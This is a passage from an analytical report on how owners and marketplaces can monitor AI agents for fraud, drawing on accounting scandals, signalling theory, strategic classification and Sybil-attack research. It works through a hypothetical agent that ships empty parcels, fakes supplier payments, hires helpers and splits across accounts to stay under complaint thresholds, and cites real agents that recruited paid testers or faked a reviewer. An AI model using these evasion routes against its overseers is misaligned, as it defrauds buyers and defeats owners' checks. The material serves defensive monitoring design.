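According to the CFTC complaint, a bank employee received one of the NFA's forms in May 2011, filled in the true balance of $7.1 million and returned it. She also told Wasendorf about the form and gave him a copy. He then sent the NFA a version showing $218,650,550. Roth testified that the confirmation the NFA received in its 2011 audit showed an inflated balance. If the complaint is right, the NFA was sent both a true answer and a false one, yet the fraud continued for another 14 months. An independent record is little help if nobody asks why it disagrees with another one. Telling Wasendorf about the form also gave him the chance to send a false version, so a monitor should ask the record keeper not to tell the agent about its request.

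The fraud ended because the NFA changed how it confirmed balances. During an examination in the summer of 2012, it told Peregrine that it would start using a web-based system. Wasendorf gave the necessary authorisation on 8 July, and the next day he left a written confession. The NFA had Peregrine's staff go to the bank and put the bank's manager on the phone. The manager said the account held about $5 million, although Peregrine had reported more than $190 million there three days earlier.

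Switching to electronic records alone would not have been enough. Wasendorf's forgeries, according to Roth, included print-outs of online bank balances. An agent that can produce a convincing bank statement can presumably also produce a convincing image of a bank's web page. The new system threatened the fraud because it sent requests directly to the bank instead of through a post office box.

The NFA then planned to require brokers to give their regulator view-only access to the bank accounts that held customers' money, so that it could check any balance at any time without asking the broker or the bank. Later, a program would compare daily figures from the banks with the brokers' own reports and raise an alert if they differed materially. The owner of an AI agent would want a similar arrangement.

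### Wirecard's trustee

Wirecard, a German payments company, reported large profits from business that partner firms in Asia supposedly handled for it. The proceeds were meant to be in trust accounts, which a third party holds on a company's behalf. In June 2020, Wirecard disclosed that its auditor, EY, could not find sufficient evidence for €1.9 billion in these accounts, about a quarter of Wirecard's balance sheet (*Date for publication of annual and consolidated financial statements 2019 delayed*, 2020). Four days later, Wirecard concluded that the money probably did not exist.

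For several years, Citadelle, an accounting firm in Singapore, had supposedly held much of the money. Its director, R Shanmugaratnam, issued 13 letters between March 2016 and April 2018 stating that Citadelle held more than €1.1 billion for Wirecard. According to the Singapore Police Force's *Two Individuals Convicted And Sentenced For Falsification Of Accounts* (2026), a court found that he meant to deceive Wirecard, its subsidiaries or its auditors, and sentenced him to ten years in prison. A businessman, James O'Sullivan, received six and a half years for instigating five of the letters. Both men said they would appeal.

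Citadelle's letters were authentic, since the firm itself had issued them. An auditor could have found the right address, posted the request in person, received the reply unopened and still got a false answer, because Citadelle's director was willing to lie to keep the business of O'Sullivan and two Wirecard executives. Wirecard did not need to own Citadelle to get false confirmations from it.

The false letters covered two years, but The Irish Times' *EY audit failings on Wirecard laid bare in ‘dynamite’ report* reports almost a decade of clean audits before the collapse. Wirecard became insolvent within days of its disclosure. All the financial records for the trust accounts were forged, according to Kurier's *Milliarden-Betrug bei Wirecard*.

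Who organised the fraud is still in dispute. Wirecard's former chief executive, Markus Braun, is on trial in Munich and denies the charges. He maintains that the Asian business was real and that others diverted its profits. finanzen.at's *Wirecard-Prozess* (2026) reports that the presiding judge said in September 2026 that the court had found no sign that the business existed. The trial was approaching its end in November.

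### Fetching the record from its keeper

The forgeries at Parmalat and Peregrine support the rule that the monitor must get the record directly from its keeper, through a channel the agent cannot touch. In both cases the bank's own records were accurate. Bank of America refuted Parmalat's forged letter when it was asked directly, and Wasendorf confessed when the NFA was about to question Peregrine's bank through a channel he could not intercept. The monitor must also act on what it receives. Peregrine's bank reportedly sent the NFA the true balance in May 2011, but this changed nothing.

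For the camera business, the owner would need separate, read-only logins to the bank, the marketplace and the courier. The agent must not know the passwords or control the email address or phone number that can reset them. The Andon Labs agent that listed its tools had a bank account, email and a phone system. Banks commonly send warnings and security codes by email and phone, so an owner who gives an agent all three also gives it control of the channels the bank would use to raise a concern. The owner should also read the records on a device that the agent does not operate. A monitoring program that runs on the agent's own computer, or that relies on the agent to download the statements, would give the agent a chance to alter the records before the owner sees them.

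The rule fails if the record's keeper is in on the fraud, as in the Wirecard case, because a secure channel then delivers a false record unaltered. One remedy is to check the keeper's own source. Citadelle claimed to hold money in escrow, which implied that a bank held it, so an auditor could have asked that bank. This works only if the auditor finds the bank independently, since a trustee that lies about the money can also supply false contact details for the bank. The monitor can also consider what the keeper would gain by lying. A courier with millions of customers has little reason to invent scans for one camera seller, but a small firm that depends on the agent's orders might have reason to.

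Even a large bank may not be independent of its customer, though. The CFTC alleges that U.S. Bank knew Wasendorf's conditions for the account were highly unusual. Its computer system contained a note that, at his request, nobody should confirm the balance. Wasendorf had been a valued customer for more than 30 years, and staff wanted to keep his goodwill. The complaint does not accuse the bank of forging anything. The bank seems to have been more obliging than complicit, but that was enough to help him.

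A keeper may also be honest but carelessly repeat what someone told it. Shanmugaratnam's brother was the sole director of another Singapore company, which O'Sullivan owned. The brother pleaded guilty to failing to use reasonable diligence when he signed letters to Wirecard, and received four weeks in prison, according to the Singapore Police Force's *Director Convicted And Jailed Four Weeks For Failing To Use Reasonable Diligence* (2024). A signature like that adds an outsider's name to a statement but no independent knowledge of whether it is true. The marketplace likewise repeats the agent's claim when it displays "shipped" because the agent clicked a button.

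No secure channel can fix this, so the rule should also limit the monitor to the parts of a record that the keeper observed itself. The monitor can rely on the bank for the date, amount and receiving account of a payment, but not for the payment reference. It can rely on the marketplace for the time when the agent marked an order as shipped, but it has to check with the courier to find out whether a parcel left the building.

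With that addition, the second premise holds for only some of the records in the table. The courier's scans and the bank's list of payments satisfy it best, though even the bank can't identify who is behind the receiving account. The IAASB, which writes the international auditing standards, also acknowledged while revising ISA 505 in the 2000s that confirmations might be less reliable than auditors expected. Some people wanted stricter rules, while others questioned whether confirmations worked at all.

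However, three famous failures are weak evidence of how often confirmation works, because a confirmation that exposes a small fraud early rarely makes the news. Roth testified that the NFA takes emergency action against eight to ten firms a year, mostly after finding fraud, and that its staff had spotted forged bank documents in several cases. He had an interest in defending his organisation's record, but most forgers are plausibly less thorough than Wasendorf.

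All three companies claimed to have money that did not exist, so one true balance could expose them. But the camera agent has its customers' money, and a confirmed balance would make the business look healthier than ever. The owner would instead have to ask the bank for records of payments to suppliers, and the courier for records of every collection since the agent's honest months.

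## What it costs to fake a signal

If the agent knows that the owner will ask about supplier payments and courier collections, it can try to produce both by paying a supplier it controls and posting empty boxes to its buyers. The third premise is that such faking usually costs too much to be worthwhile, or leaves other traces. Economists have studied the same problem in job applicants for decades, and biologists have studied it in peacocks.

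### Spence's job applicants

In *Job Market Signaling*, Spence (1973) asked how an employer can tell good workers from poor ones before hiring them. In his example, some workers are worth 1 to the employer and others 2. The employer cannot see which is which, but can see how much education each worker has. Education makes nobody more productive, and a unit of it costs a less productive worker 1 and a more productive worker 0.5, counting effort as well as money.

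The employer pays a wage of 2 to anyone with a required amount of education and 1 to everyone else. Each worker compares 1 with 2 minus the cost of the education.

| Education required | Less productive worker keeps | More productive worker keeps | Who studies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 2 − 0.8 = 1.2 | 2 − 0.4 = 1.6 | Everyone |
| 1.5 | 2 − 1.5 = 0.5 | 2 − 0.75 = 1.25 | Only the more productive |
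| 2.5 | 2 − 2.5 = −0.5 | 2 − 1.25 = 0.75 | Nobody |

Any requirement between 1 and 2 separates the two groups perfectly. If education cost both groups the same, they would make the same choice whatever the requirement, and the employer could not tell them apart. Spence's critical assumption is therefore that the signal costs less for people who have more of the quality in question. A signal can meet this condition for one kind of job but not another.

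The more productive workers bear the cost of being told apart from the less productive ones. If a fifth of workers are less productive and nobody can signal, the employer pays everyone the average, 1.8. With a signaling requirement of 1.5, the more productive workers keep only 1.25 after the cost of meeting it. A marketplace that demands expensive proof of honesty from every seller could similarly harm the honest ones.

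Spence uses the word "signal" only for things people can change about themselves, and calls the things they cannot change "indices". Age is an index because people cannot control how fast they age. The age of a bank account is similar, although an agent might get hold of someone else's older account.

### Peacocks, fish and punishment

Amotz Zahavi proposed the handicap principle in 1975 to explain why a weak peacock doesn't grow the tail of a strong one. He argued that a signal must burden its sender to be reliable. A showy tail makes survival harder, so a male that survives with one must be of high quality. *Biological Signals as Handicaps* (Grafen, 1990) turned the idea into a mathematical model and proved that stable, honest signalling can exist under fairly general conditions. In the model, extra display harms a low-quality male more than a high-quality one, which is much the same condition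 as Spence's.

Grafen concluded that he had vindicated Zahavi, and many textbooks adopted the handicap principle. In *The Handicap Principle*, Penn and Számadó (2019) argue that this was a mistake. The males in Grafen's model put as much into display as their condition justifies, and waste has no value in itself. Penn and Számadó also review later theoretical work, which found that the costs honest signallers actually incur are neither necessary nor sufficient to keep signals honest. Signals can also stay honest because senders differ in what they gain from them.

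The camera business shows why a high price isn't enough to make a signal reliable. The business makes $30 on each camera, or $1,200 a week, if it trades honestly. If it ships nothing, it keeps the full $150, or $6,000 a week, until someone stops it. Suppose the marketplace sold a "trusted seller" badge for $2,000 a week. An honest seller would lose $800 a week by buying it, while a fraudulent one would still make $4,000, so most of the buyers would be fraudulent.

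A courier's scan is a better signal and costs much less. An honest seller pays nothing extra for it, because the camera has to go by courier anyway, but a seller with no camera to send must spend $10 to get a scan. The strength of a signal depends on how much more it costs a cheat than an honest sender, who may pay almost nothing.

Punishment can create that difference. *Social structure, opportunistic punishment and the evolution of honest signaling* models agents that have no memory and no interest in telling the truth, but punish anyone who deceives them. Signals become reliable if the punishment is harsh enough, but some deception persists if it is milder. Similarly, each camera buyer may deal with the business only once and know nothing about the other buyers, but anyone who opens an empty box has a reason to complain.

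*Real‐time social selection maintains honesty of a dynamic visual signal* found such punishment among cooperative fish that signal with a facial stripe. Researchers artificially darkened the stripe on some fish and paled it on others. Compared with untreated fish, those with darkened stripes received 2.6 times as much aggression and those with paled stripes received 1.5 times as much, so other fish punished false signals in either direction.

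Penn and Számadó do not count punishment as a handicap, since it is not a cost of producing the signal. Számadó, Zachar and Penn (2025), in *A general signalling theory*, go further and argue that trade-offs, rather than costs or handicaps, explain honesty in general. Whether or not biologists settle their dispute over terms, a monitor can use the fact that a signal that takes few resources to produce can be trustworthy if faking it is likely to harm the faker.

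### When faking does not pay

Four quantities determine whether a fake is worthwhile:

- *G* is what the agent gains, compared with honest trading, if the false signal passes.
- *c* is the cost of producing the false signal.
- *p* is the chance that someone exposes it.
- *F* is what the agent loses if that happens, including any gains it has to give back.

Faking is unprofitable when

*c* + *pF* > *G*.

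Suppose the camera agent sends empty parcels for a week. It saves $120 on each of 40 orders, so *G* is $4,800. Postage, *c*, is $400. The expected penalty, *pF*, must exceed $4,400 to make the fraud unprofitable. The more the agent would lose if exposed, the lower the chance of exposure needs to be.

| What the agent loses if exposed | *F* | Chance of exposure needed |
|---|---|---|
| The week's sales, which the marketplace refunds to buyers | $6,000 | More than 73% |
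| The same, plus a $20,000 deposit | $26,000 | More than 17% |
| The same, plus a year of honest profit | $88,400 | More than 5% |

The deposit costs an honest seller little more than lost interest, because the marketplace eventually returns it, whereas a dishonest seller expects to lose it. But the marketplace must be careful about false alarms, since honest sellers would not want to put down a deposit they expect to lose by mistake.

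The calculation assumes that *F* affects the agent's decision. A human fraudster may fear prison, but nobody can imprison an agent, and its owner may have to pay the fine. An agent that tries to maximise the business's profit would presumably count the loss of a deposit, but it might ignore a year of future profit if its task ends tonight. The agent that recruited paid testers for an iPhone app had only 24 hours to grow the business, so it had little reason to protect the app's reputation after that. A deposit the marketplace already holds is therefore a more dependable penalty than the possible loss of future business.

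A large payment can also be cheap to fake. If the agent pays a "supplier" that it controls, it keeps the money and loses only the transfer fees and whatever it spent to set up the second account. A payment is expensive to fake only if the money goes to someone who will not give it back.

### Announcing the test

If a monitor publishes its test, dishonest agents can try to change what it measures so that they pass. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) describes this as a game between a Jury and a Contestant. The Jury designs a classifier, a rule that sorts cases into categories such as "approve" and "reject". The Contestant learns the rule and may change its features, at a cost, to get a better result. The Jury wants to classify Contestants by their original features, so it has to anticipate these changes when it chooses the rule.

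Suppose a marketplace approves sellers by their number of confirmed deliveries. Honest sellers have at least 100 and dishonest ones have at most 60, so a cutoff of 80 would separate them perfectly if nobody faked deliveries. But if approval is worth $500 and each fake delivery costs $10, a dishonest seller would pay for up to 50 of them, so any who started with 30 or more could reach 80.

The marketplace could raise the cutoff to 111 deliveries. A dishonest seller with 60 would need 51 more, which would cost $510 and not be worth it. An honest seller with 100 would need 11 more and would pay at most $110. The higher cutoff would again separate honest sellers from dishonest ones perfectly, but some honest sellers would have to spend money to qualify.

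Hardt and colleagues found efficient ways to learn nearly optimal rules when the costs have a convenient mathematical form. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) cites their proof that finding the best rule in general is NP-hard, which means that no known method can solve every large case in a reasonable time. It also proves that even finding a rule that no small change would improve is intractable, under a standard assumption in computer science. These results are a reason to doubt that anyone can find a perfect rule for combining thousands of signals. But they concern the worst cases, so a marketplace can still set a sensible cutoff for deliveries.

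In the basic game, the Jury never investigates anyone, so it leaves *p* at zero and relies entirely on *c*. *Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever* (2026) identifies audit risk as the missing lever. For the camera business, occasionally asking a buyer to photograph a parcel's contents might deter more fraud than raising the cutoff again, and it would not force honest sellers to make extra deliveries.

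### An experiment in Kenya

Hardt and colleagues assumed that the Jury knows how much each change costs. Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight measured those costs in a field experiment for *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (2020) and reanalysed the experiment in *Manipulation-Robust Prediction* (2025).

Many Kenyans borrow small sums through apps that approve loans based on how applicants use their phones. At the time of the experiment, 27 percent of the country's adults had such a loan outstanding. Applicants have a reason to imitate good borrowers. In one case the researchers cite, a fraudster studied a lender's decisions for months, worked out the rule for approving loans, took $30,000 in a single day and disappeared.

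Regulations prevented the researchers from making loans, so they paid people to look like a particular type of phone user. They recruited 1,557 adults in Nairobi, who installed an app that recorded more than 1,000 features of their phone use, such as calls, texts and battery level. In some weeks, participants received a flat payment, which showed how they behaved when they had no reason to change. In other weeks, the app offered each participant a reward or penalty for one behavior, choosing the behavior and the amount at random. For example, it might pay 12 Kenyan shillings, about 12 US cents, for every incoming call.

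The researchers inferred the cost of changing each behavior from how much people changed it when rewarded. They assumed that a change of *d* units costs ½*kd*², so each further unit costs more than the last. A person who earns *b* for each unit does best by choosing *d* = *b*/*k*. A large response to a small reward therefore means *k* is low and the behavior is cheap to fake. The online appendix by Björkegren and colleagues (2026) lists *k* for more than 60 behaviors. The last column of the table below gives *d* for a reward of one cent per unit.

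| Behavior | *k* | Extra units per week for one cent each |
|---|---|---|
| Texts sent | 0.035 | 29 |
| Texts received | 0.037 | 27 |
| Calls made | 0.48 | 2.1 |
| Calls received | 1.11 | 0.9 |
| Different people called in working hours | 1.70 | 0.6 |
| Different people calling the user in working hours | 6.67 | 0.15 |

Calls were harder to fake than texts, and calls from other people were harder still. Increasing the number of different people who rang during working hours was about four times as costly as ringing more people. But received texts were almost as easy to fake as sent ones. When the app rewarded missed incoming calls, participants also sent more texts, perhaps to ask friends to ring them. Friends' cooperation seems easy to get, so a monitor that counts messages from outsiders should check who those outsiders are.

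In the final stage, participants could earn up to 1,000 shillings if the app guessed, for example, that they had a high income. The researchers compared an ordinary rule, which they fitted to people's normal behavior using a standard statistical method, LASSO, with one that allowed for the cost of faking. To identify high earners, the ordinary rule added 0.625 cents for each call made, deducted 0.395 cents for each text sent, and added 0.065 cents for each text received. The adjusted rule kept most of the reward for calls, cut the deduction for each sent text to 0.107 cents, and ignored the total number of received texts. It also deducted a little for evening texts.

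Some participants saw the exact formula and could use a calculator to check how much different behavior would earn. Others knew only what type of person the app was looking for. The table shows the typical error in the weekly payments, averaged over all the characteristics the app estimated.

| Situation | Ordinary rule | Adjusted rule |
|---|---|---|
| Normal behavior, with no reward for changing it | $3.66 | $3.74 |
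| Participants do not know the rule | $3.78 | $3.71 |
| Participants know the rule | $4.64 | $4.13 |

The adjusted rule was slightly worse than the ordinary rule when nobody was gaming it, but its error was 11 percent lower when everyone knew how the rule in use worked. Compared with using the ordinary rule undisclosed, disclosing it raised the error by 23 percent, while disclosing the adjusted rule instead raised the error by 9.3 percent.

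Those gains are worthwhile, but the rules were not very accurate to begin with. Phone use explained only about 3 percent of the variation in income, and the payments averaged less than $4 a week. The improvement across all characteristics could be distinguished from chance, but the improvement for income alone was too small. The experiment supports adjusting for the cost of faking, but it doesn't show that a monitor could identify a determined fraudster this way.

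Keeping the rule secret helped somewhat. People moved in the rewarded direction in 75.4 percent of the estimated effects when they had the formula, and in 38.5 percent when they didn't. But the fraudster who took $30,000 did so without the formula. An agent that could try many variations and record the results might also work out a secret rule, and a monitor might not notice until the rule had failed.

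Many companies respond by retraining their rule on the latest behavior. In a simulation designed to show this approach's weakness, the retrained rule kept switching between two bad versions, one that relied on an easily faked behavior and one that gave it no weight after people had faked it. Retraining worked better in simulations based on the Kenyan data, where it nearly matched the adjusted rule after about four rounds and then got worse.

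Björkegren and colleagues found in simulations that the simpler approach of discarding every easily faked signal also lost useful information, and that their adjusted rule did better. An owner who distrusts the camera agent's marketplace messages could likewise give them less weight without ignoring them.

The harm from faking also depends on who finds it easy. If everyone could inflate their call count by the same amount, the ranking would stay the same. In Kenya, someone at the 90th percentile of gaming ability found it twice as easy to change their behavior as someone at the 10th percentile, which made the differences the app was meant to measure harder to detect. An AI agent and an ordinary human seller could differ much more in how easily they can fake a signal. If the dishonest sellers are also the best at faking, a high score might even suggest that a seller is dishonest.

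### When some frauds are worth more than others

Unlike fraudsters, the Kenyan participants were all playing for similar small prizes. In *Adversarial Robustness for Tabular Data through Cost and Utility Awareness*, Kireev, Kulynych and Troncoso (2022) study systems that make decisions from tables of data, such as fraud detectors. They argue that defenders should consider both what it costs an attacker to change an entry and how much the attacker would gain. Much of the earlier work on fooling AI systems dealt with images, where the usual question is whether a person would notice the change, but a change to a table of transactions can be worthwhile for the attacker even if it is obvious.

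This lets a defender focus its effort on expensive orders. If making an order look genuine costs $30, a fraudster would spend that on a $2,000 order but not on a $20 one. A detector that treats the two orders alike would waste effort checking for fakes that aren't worth making, and might protect the expensive order too lightly. For the camera business, a marketplace could accept a courier's scan for a cheap lens cap and require a signature for a camera.

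### Which costs fall for an AI agent

Björkegren and colleagues suggest that a model of what faking costs could predict how faking would change if, say, the price of phone calls changed. AI changes many of these costs at once, so estimates based on people may be far too high for an agent.

Writing is the clearest example of a signal that is easier for an agent to fake than for a person. A human fraudster who has to send 40 buyers different, plausible excuses every week will get tired or start copying and pasting. An agent can write all 40 in minutes and adapt each to the buyer's previous messages. It can also give a fake supplier a name, a history and a consistent writing style. The agent that invented its own reviewer on GitHub had already combined these skills. A monitor should therefore give fluent emails, detailed invoices and long conversations less weight than when a person had to write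 them.

Getting the details right also takes less effort than it used to. Forgers often give themselves away with a wrong date or an invoice number that appears twice. An agent can check each document against all the others before it sends anything. It still makes mistakes, but they are likely to become rarer, which would make a monitor that relies on them less effective.

Patience is harder to classify. A human fraudster who waits six months gives up six months of life, while an agent can wait without getting bored. Requiring a long record still delays the fraud, because neither can make the time pass faster. But an agent may profit from the wait. The camera agent earned $1,200 a week and built a good reputation during its honest months.

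A long record deters fraud mainly because the agent can lose it. Suppose the marketplace closes the account after four weeks of empty parcels, without recovering any money. The agent has made $17,600 more than it would have honestly, or nearly 15 weeks of honest profit. It would do better to stay honest if it expected to trade for at least 15 weeks beyond those four and cared about the money it would make then. A slower fraud might last longer, but it would bring in less each week.

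Four other costs seem likely to hold up better.

Putting money at risk costs an agent as much as it costs anyone else. An agent cannot produce a $20,000 deposit by generating text, although it might fund one with the proceeds of an earlier fraud. The deposit must also be held where the agent cannot withdraw it.

Legal identity still depends on a person or a registered company. An agent can invent a persona for an email exchange, but it has to get past an identity check to open a bank account. AI may make forged documents more convincing, so how hard this is depends on how good the bank's check is.

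Physical delivery requires someone to move an object. In the Kenyan appendix, the behavior with the highest estimated cost was spending time close to the researchers' office. Its units make it hard to compare with sending a text, but the result is consistent with the idea that physical presence is harder to fake than a statement.

An agent can't easily get strangers to cooperate when their interests conflict with its own. A buyer who lost $150 on a camera that never arrived has little reason to say it did. The agent could refund the buyer to keep them quiet, but then it would give up the money it stole.

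This division is a judgement rather than a measurement, and people are not very good at judging these costs. Björkegren and colleagues asked 171 people, including researchers and staff of their partner organisation, to predict how Kenyans would respond to the rewards. The costs implied by their predictions had a correlation of only 0.30 with the measured costs. A marketplace could run a similar experiment to find out which signals are costly for agents to fake, offering agents in a test environment a small reward for changing one record at a time.

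### Agents can hire people

One objection is that an agent can pay humans to do whatever it cannot do itself. People already work for agents. The agent with the iPhone app budgeted about $2 for each of its testers, and Andon Labs' agents run shops with human staff. An agent could hire someone to post a parcel, answer a phone or sign a letter. Even a respectable outsider may sign false letters to keep a client, as the accountant did for Wirecard.

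The objection is right that an agent could get any of these things done. It would have to pay a person, but for simple tasks that may cost very little. A monitor shouldn't assume that a human voice on the phone means a human is in charge.

But hiring people, unlike generating text, raises *c* in the condition *c* + *pF* > *G* roughly in proportion to the size of the fraud, because 400 parcels need about ten times as much handling as 40. It also tends to raise *p*, because each person the agent hires may remember something, keep the messages or go to the police. Someone who understands the scheme might demand more money for the risk, or take the agent's money and do nothing. A helper who doesn't know about the fraud costs less, but can still tell an investigator who arranged the job and what was in the box.

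Hired people can also add good reports more easily than they can remove bad ones. Suppose the camera agent pays 40 people $2 each every week to praise the business. For $80 a week, it could make half the feedback positive. A marketplace that looks only at the average rating might react slowly. One that counts buyers who report that their order never arrived would still find up to 40 of them, no matter how many people the agent hires.

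The objection is strongest for identity checks. If a real person agrees to open an account and let the agent use it, the account will pass the bank's check because the name and documents are genuine. The agent needs that person's help only once for each account, and may keep using the account long after the person has stopped watching it.

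## One actor behind many accounts

An agent that gets one account past a bank's or marketplace's checks can try to open more. The camera agent takes money for 40 cameras a week that it never ships. Suppose the marketplace investigates any seller who draws more than five non-delivery complaints in a week. A single account would soon pass that limit, but the agent could stay under it by selling four cameras a week from each of ten accounts, and buyers would still lose $6,000 a week.

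Splitting also reduces the penalty. If the marketplace closes one account out of ten, the agent loses a tenth of its sales and keeps the other nine accounts. The accounts can also praise one another, as the agent in AISI's exercise did when it used a second GitHub account to vouch for its own code. However, the good reviews from the agent's honest months stay with the original account. Whether splitting is worthwhile therefore depends on how hard it is to appear as someone new.

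### The Sybil problem

Computer scientists call it a Sybil attack when one participant in a network poses as many. In *The Sybil Attack* (2002), Douceur considered networks in which strangers' computers store files for one another. Such a network keeps copies on several machines in case one fails or cheats, but the copies don't protect against this if the machines are really one machine under different names. Douceur distinguishes an entity, the machine itself, from an identity, the name it presents. To check whether two identities belong to different entities, a participant who knows the others only through their messages can ask a trusted authority, test the identities directly, or rely on the word of identities it has already accepted.

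A direct test must set a task that one entity could not do for many identities at once, such as solving a hard puzzle within a time limit. Douceur proved that an attacker with a hundred times the resources of the weakest honest participant can still pass as a hundred participants. If the tests are run at different times, the attacker can pass as any number of participants, because it can finish one puzzle and use the same machine for the next.

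The same reasoning applies to a seller's deposit. If the marketplace returned a $20,000 deposit after a month's probation, the agent could reuse the money to open one account after another. If the marketplace instead held each deposit until the account closed, keeping ten accounts open would tie up $200,000.

Vouching has a similar weakness. If a network admits any newcomer that three members vouch for, an attacker that controls three members can add as many more identities as it likes.

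Douceur concluded that without a central authority, Sybil attacks are always possible except under assumptions that no large system can meet. *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack* agrees that only trusted certification could eliminate them completely, but adds that the certifying authority must ensure that each entity gets exactly one identity. Many systems rely on another party for this. For example, a website that requires a phone number from every new user relies on phone companies to make numbers scarce. Douceur warned that a system protected this way can lose its protection when the other party changes its practices.

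### What a new identity costs

Most online platforms text a code to a phone number before they open an account. Vendors with large banks of SIM cards sell the use of their numbers to people who want fake accounts. *Mapping the online manipulation economy* (Science, 2025) introduced the Cambridge Online Trust and Safety Index, which tracks these vendors' daily prices for more than 500 platforms in 197 countries.

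To build the index, researchers identified 17 vendors and shortlisted the ten with the most web traffic. They calculate prices from four of these at a time and keep the others in reserve, according to the University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms*. The averages below cover the year to July 2025.

| Country | Price per verification | Platform | Price per verification, worldwide |
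|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | $4.93 | WhatsApp | $1.02 |
| Australia | $3.24 | Telegram | $0.89 |
| United States | $0.26 | Amazon | $0.12 |
| United Kingdom | $0.10 | Instagram | $0.10 |
| Russia | $0.08 | Shopify | $0.08 |

A verification in Japan costs about 60 times as much as one in Russia. The researchers attribute the high prices in Japan and Australia to expensive SIM cards and rules that require photo ID. Prices elsewhere can be very low because a vendor can use one SIM card for hundreds of platforms.

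Demand also raises prices. In the month before 61 national elections, prices rose by an average of 12 percent for Telegram and 15 percent for WhatsApp, which show users' phone numbers and so reveal their country. The researchers found no such link for Facebook or Instagram, where an account registered in one country can easily pass as one from another. A marketplace that accepts phone numbers from any country may therefore get only as much protection as the price of a number in the cheapest country provides.

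These prices cover a text message and don't guarantee a working account. When the researchers tried to verify fake US Facebook accounts, they succeeded 21 percent of the time with one large vendor and over 90 percent with another. At the 21 percent rate, a 26-cent verification would cost about $1.24 per verified account. Many platforms now recognise and block the cheaper, internet-based numbers.

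That is still a tiny fraction of what an account can earn. Each of the camera agent's ten accounts takes in $600 a week. If an account lasts three weeks before the marketplace closes it, it brings in $1,800, and even the Japanese price would barely reduce the profit. Phone verification therefore won't deter someone who wants ten fake shops, though it can deter someone who wants a million fake followers.

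### Borrowing a real person's account

Fake buyers and reviewers may need only a phone number, but a seller also needs somewhere to receive the money. To get past a bank's identity check, the agent could move money through an account in another person's name, known as a mule account.

Mule accounts are common. O'Donoghue (2025) reported in *UK’s FCA watchdog highlights sharp rise in ‘money mules’* that more than 225,000 people in the UK acted as money mules in 2024, 23 percent more than in 2023. Cifas' *Nearly three in five (59%) fraud-risk cases linked to identity fraud* (2026) gives a much lower figure of just over 13,000 cases in the first half of 2026. Cifas is a non-profit that runs the National Fraud Database, in which British firms share records of fraud. People under 30 accounted for 57 percent of its mule cases.

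The two figures differ partly because filing a case in the database requires evidence that the customer knew the money was, or might be, criminal. Banks also report unevenly. The UK's financial regulator, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), found in *Firms' use of the National Fraud Database (NFD)* (2025) that 25 firms removed 194,084 mules between January 2022 and September 2023 but reported only 37 percent of them to the database. Cifas recorded 69 percent more mule cases in the first half of 2026 than a year earlier. Filings had fallen by 17 percent in the first half of 2025, according to Payments Industry Intelligence's *UK money mule surge highlights fraud as national security threat*, so the later rise may partly reflect a low starting point. None of these figures includes undetected mules.

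A borrowed account can also have an established history. *Following the Fraud* (Westmore and Owen, 2025) analysed £7.2 million that left known mule accounts at Lloyds Bank over eight weeks in 2024. About 60 percent of the accounts were more than a year old, and about 20 percent more than five years old. These figures suggest that fraudsters can often borrow an old account instead of waiting for a new one to age. The data come from a single bank, whose parent company funded the study, and newer banks may see a different pattern.

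An identity check still makes accounts harder to get, because the agent has to find ten people instead of buying ten text messages. But the number of known mules shows that fraudsters can find many such people.

### Finding the links

A monitor that can't stop one actor from opening several accounts can try to link the accounts by features they share. Most of these features also have innocent explanations.

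| What the accounts share | Who could notice | Possible innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| A device | Bank, marketplace | Members of a household share a computer |
| A postal address | Bank, marketplace, courier | Flatmates, or customers of a mail-forwarding office |
| A payment card | Marketplace, card company | One relative pays for another |
| Hours of activity | Bank, marketplace | Unrelated sellers use the same software |
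| A destination for their money | Banks | Unrelated sellers buy from the same wholesaler |

The FCA's *Proceeds of fraud* (2023), a review of banks and payment firms, found that some accepted several customers using the same device with no clear reason. The FCA calls this a typical characteristic of mule accounts, because a customer may have sold the account details to a "mule herder" who now controls many accounts. Some firms also accepted several customers at one address without enough checks. The FCA recommends that firms ask for an explanation, such as a shared household, rather than assume guilt.

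The destination of the money may be harder to disguise than a device or an address, because the agent or whoever it works for eventually needs to spend the proceeds. If ten camera sellers with different names and addresses all send their earnings to one account within days, they are probably connected. The agent could use ten destinations, but it would have to obtain and control those as well.

Tracing the money requires speed. In the data that Westmore and Owen studied, more than half the money left the mule accounts within an hour, and less than 15 percent was still there after a day. Some British banks use a tool that traces suspicious money from account to account across the country's instant payment system. The FCA found in its 2025 review that most firms investigated alerts about the first account to receive a victim's money, but responded less to alerts about accounts further along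 the chain, where money from several mules could converge. No single bank can see the whole chain, so tracing it also depends on banks sharing their data.

Honest AI agents could make some links between accounts less informative. Hundreds of unrelated shops might use the same agent product, which would run on the same cloud servers, write in a similar style and answer buyers at all hours. A monitor used to human sellers might mistake the shops for one actor. Shared bank accounts and owners would remain useful evidence, because separate businesses have little reason to mix their money.

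### 24,000 accounts at Anthropic

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) gives an unusually detailed account of linking accounts on a large scale. Anthropic accuses three Chinese AI laboratories of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. The laboratories were allegedly practising distillation, or training one model on the outputs of a stronger one. Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, and says the laboratories got access through resellers that ran networks of fake accounts.

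| Laboratory | Exchanges | Evidence that Anthropic cites |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Identical traffic patterns, shared payment methods and coordinated timing; request metadata that led to specific researchers |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Request metadata that matched the public profiles of senior staff |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Request metadata and technical infrastructure; timing that matched its public product plans |

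The accounts averaged fewer than 700 exchanges each, which could be normal for a busy programmer. The content didn't always look suspicious either. In one example, the user asked Claude to act as an expert data analyst and explain its reasoning. Anthropic became suspicious because variations of this prompt arrived tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts, all aimed at the same narrow skill. Someone reviewing one account at a time would probably have missed this pattern.

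Showing that accounts belong together is easier than showing who is behind them. Shared payment methods and matching schedules suggested that the DeepSeek accounts had a common operator. Anthropic relied on request metadata, the technical details that accompany each message, to name the laboratory. In some cases, other companies had seen the same actors on their own platforms. Other evidence is weaker. MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Anthropic model within 24 hours of its release, but many honest customers also switch quickly.

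Moonshot used different types of accounts, which made it harder to recognise its activity as one operation. One reseller network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the laboratories' requests with those of unrelated customers. When Anthropic banned an account, a new one took its place.

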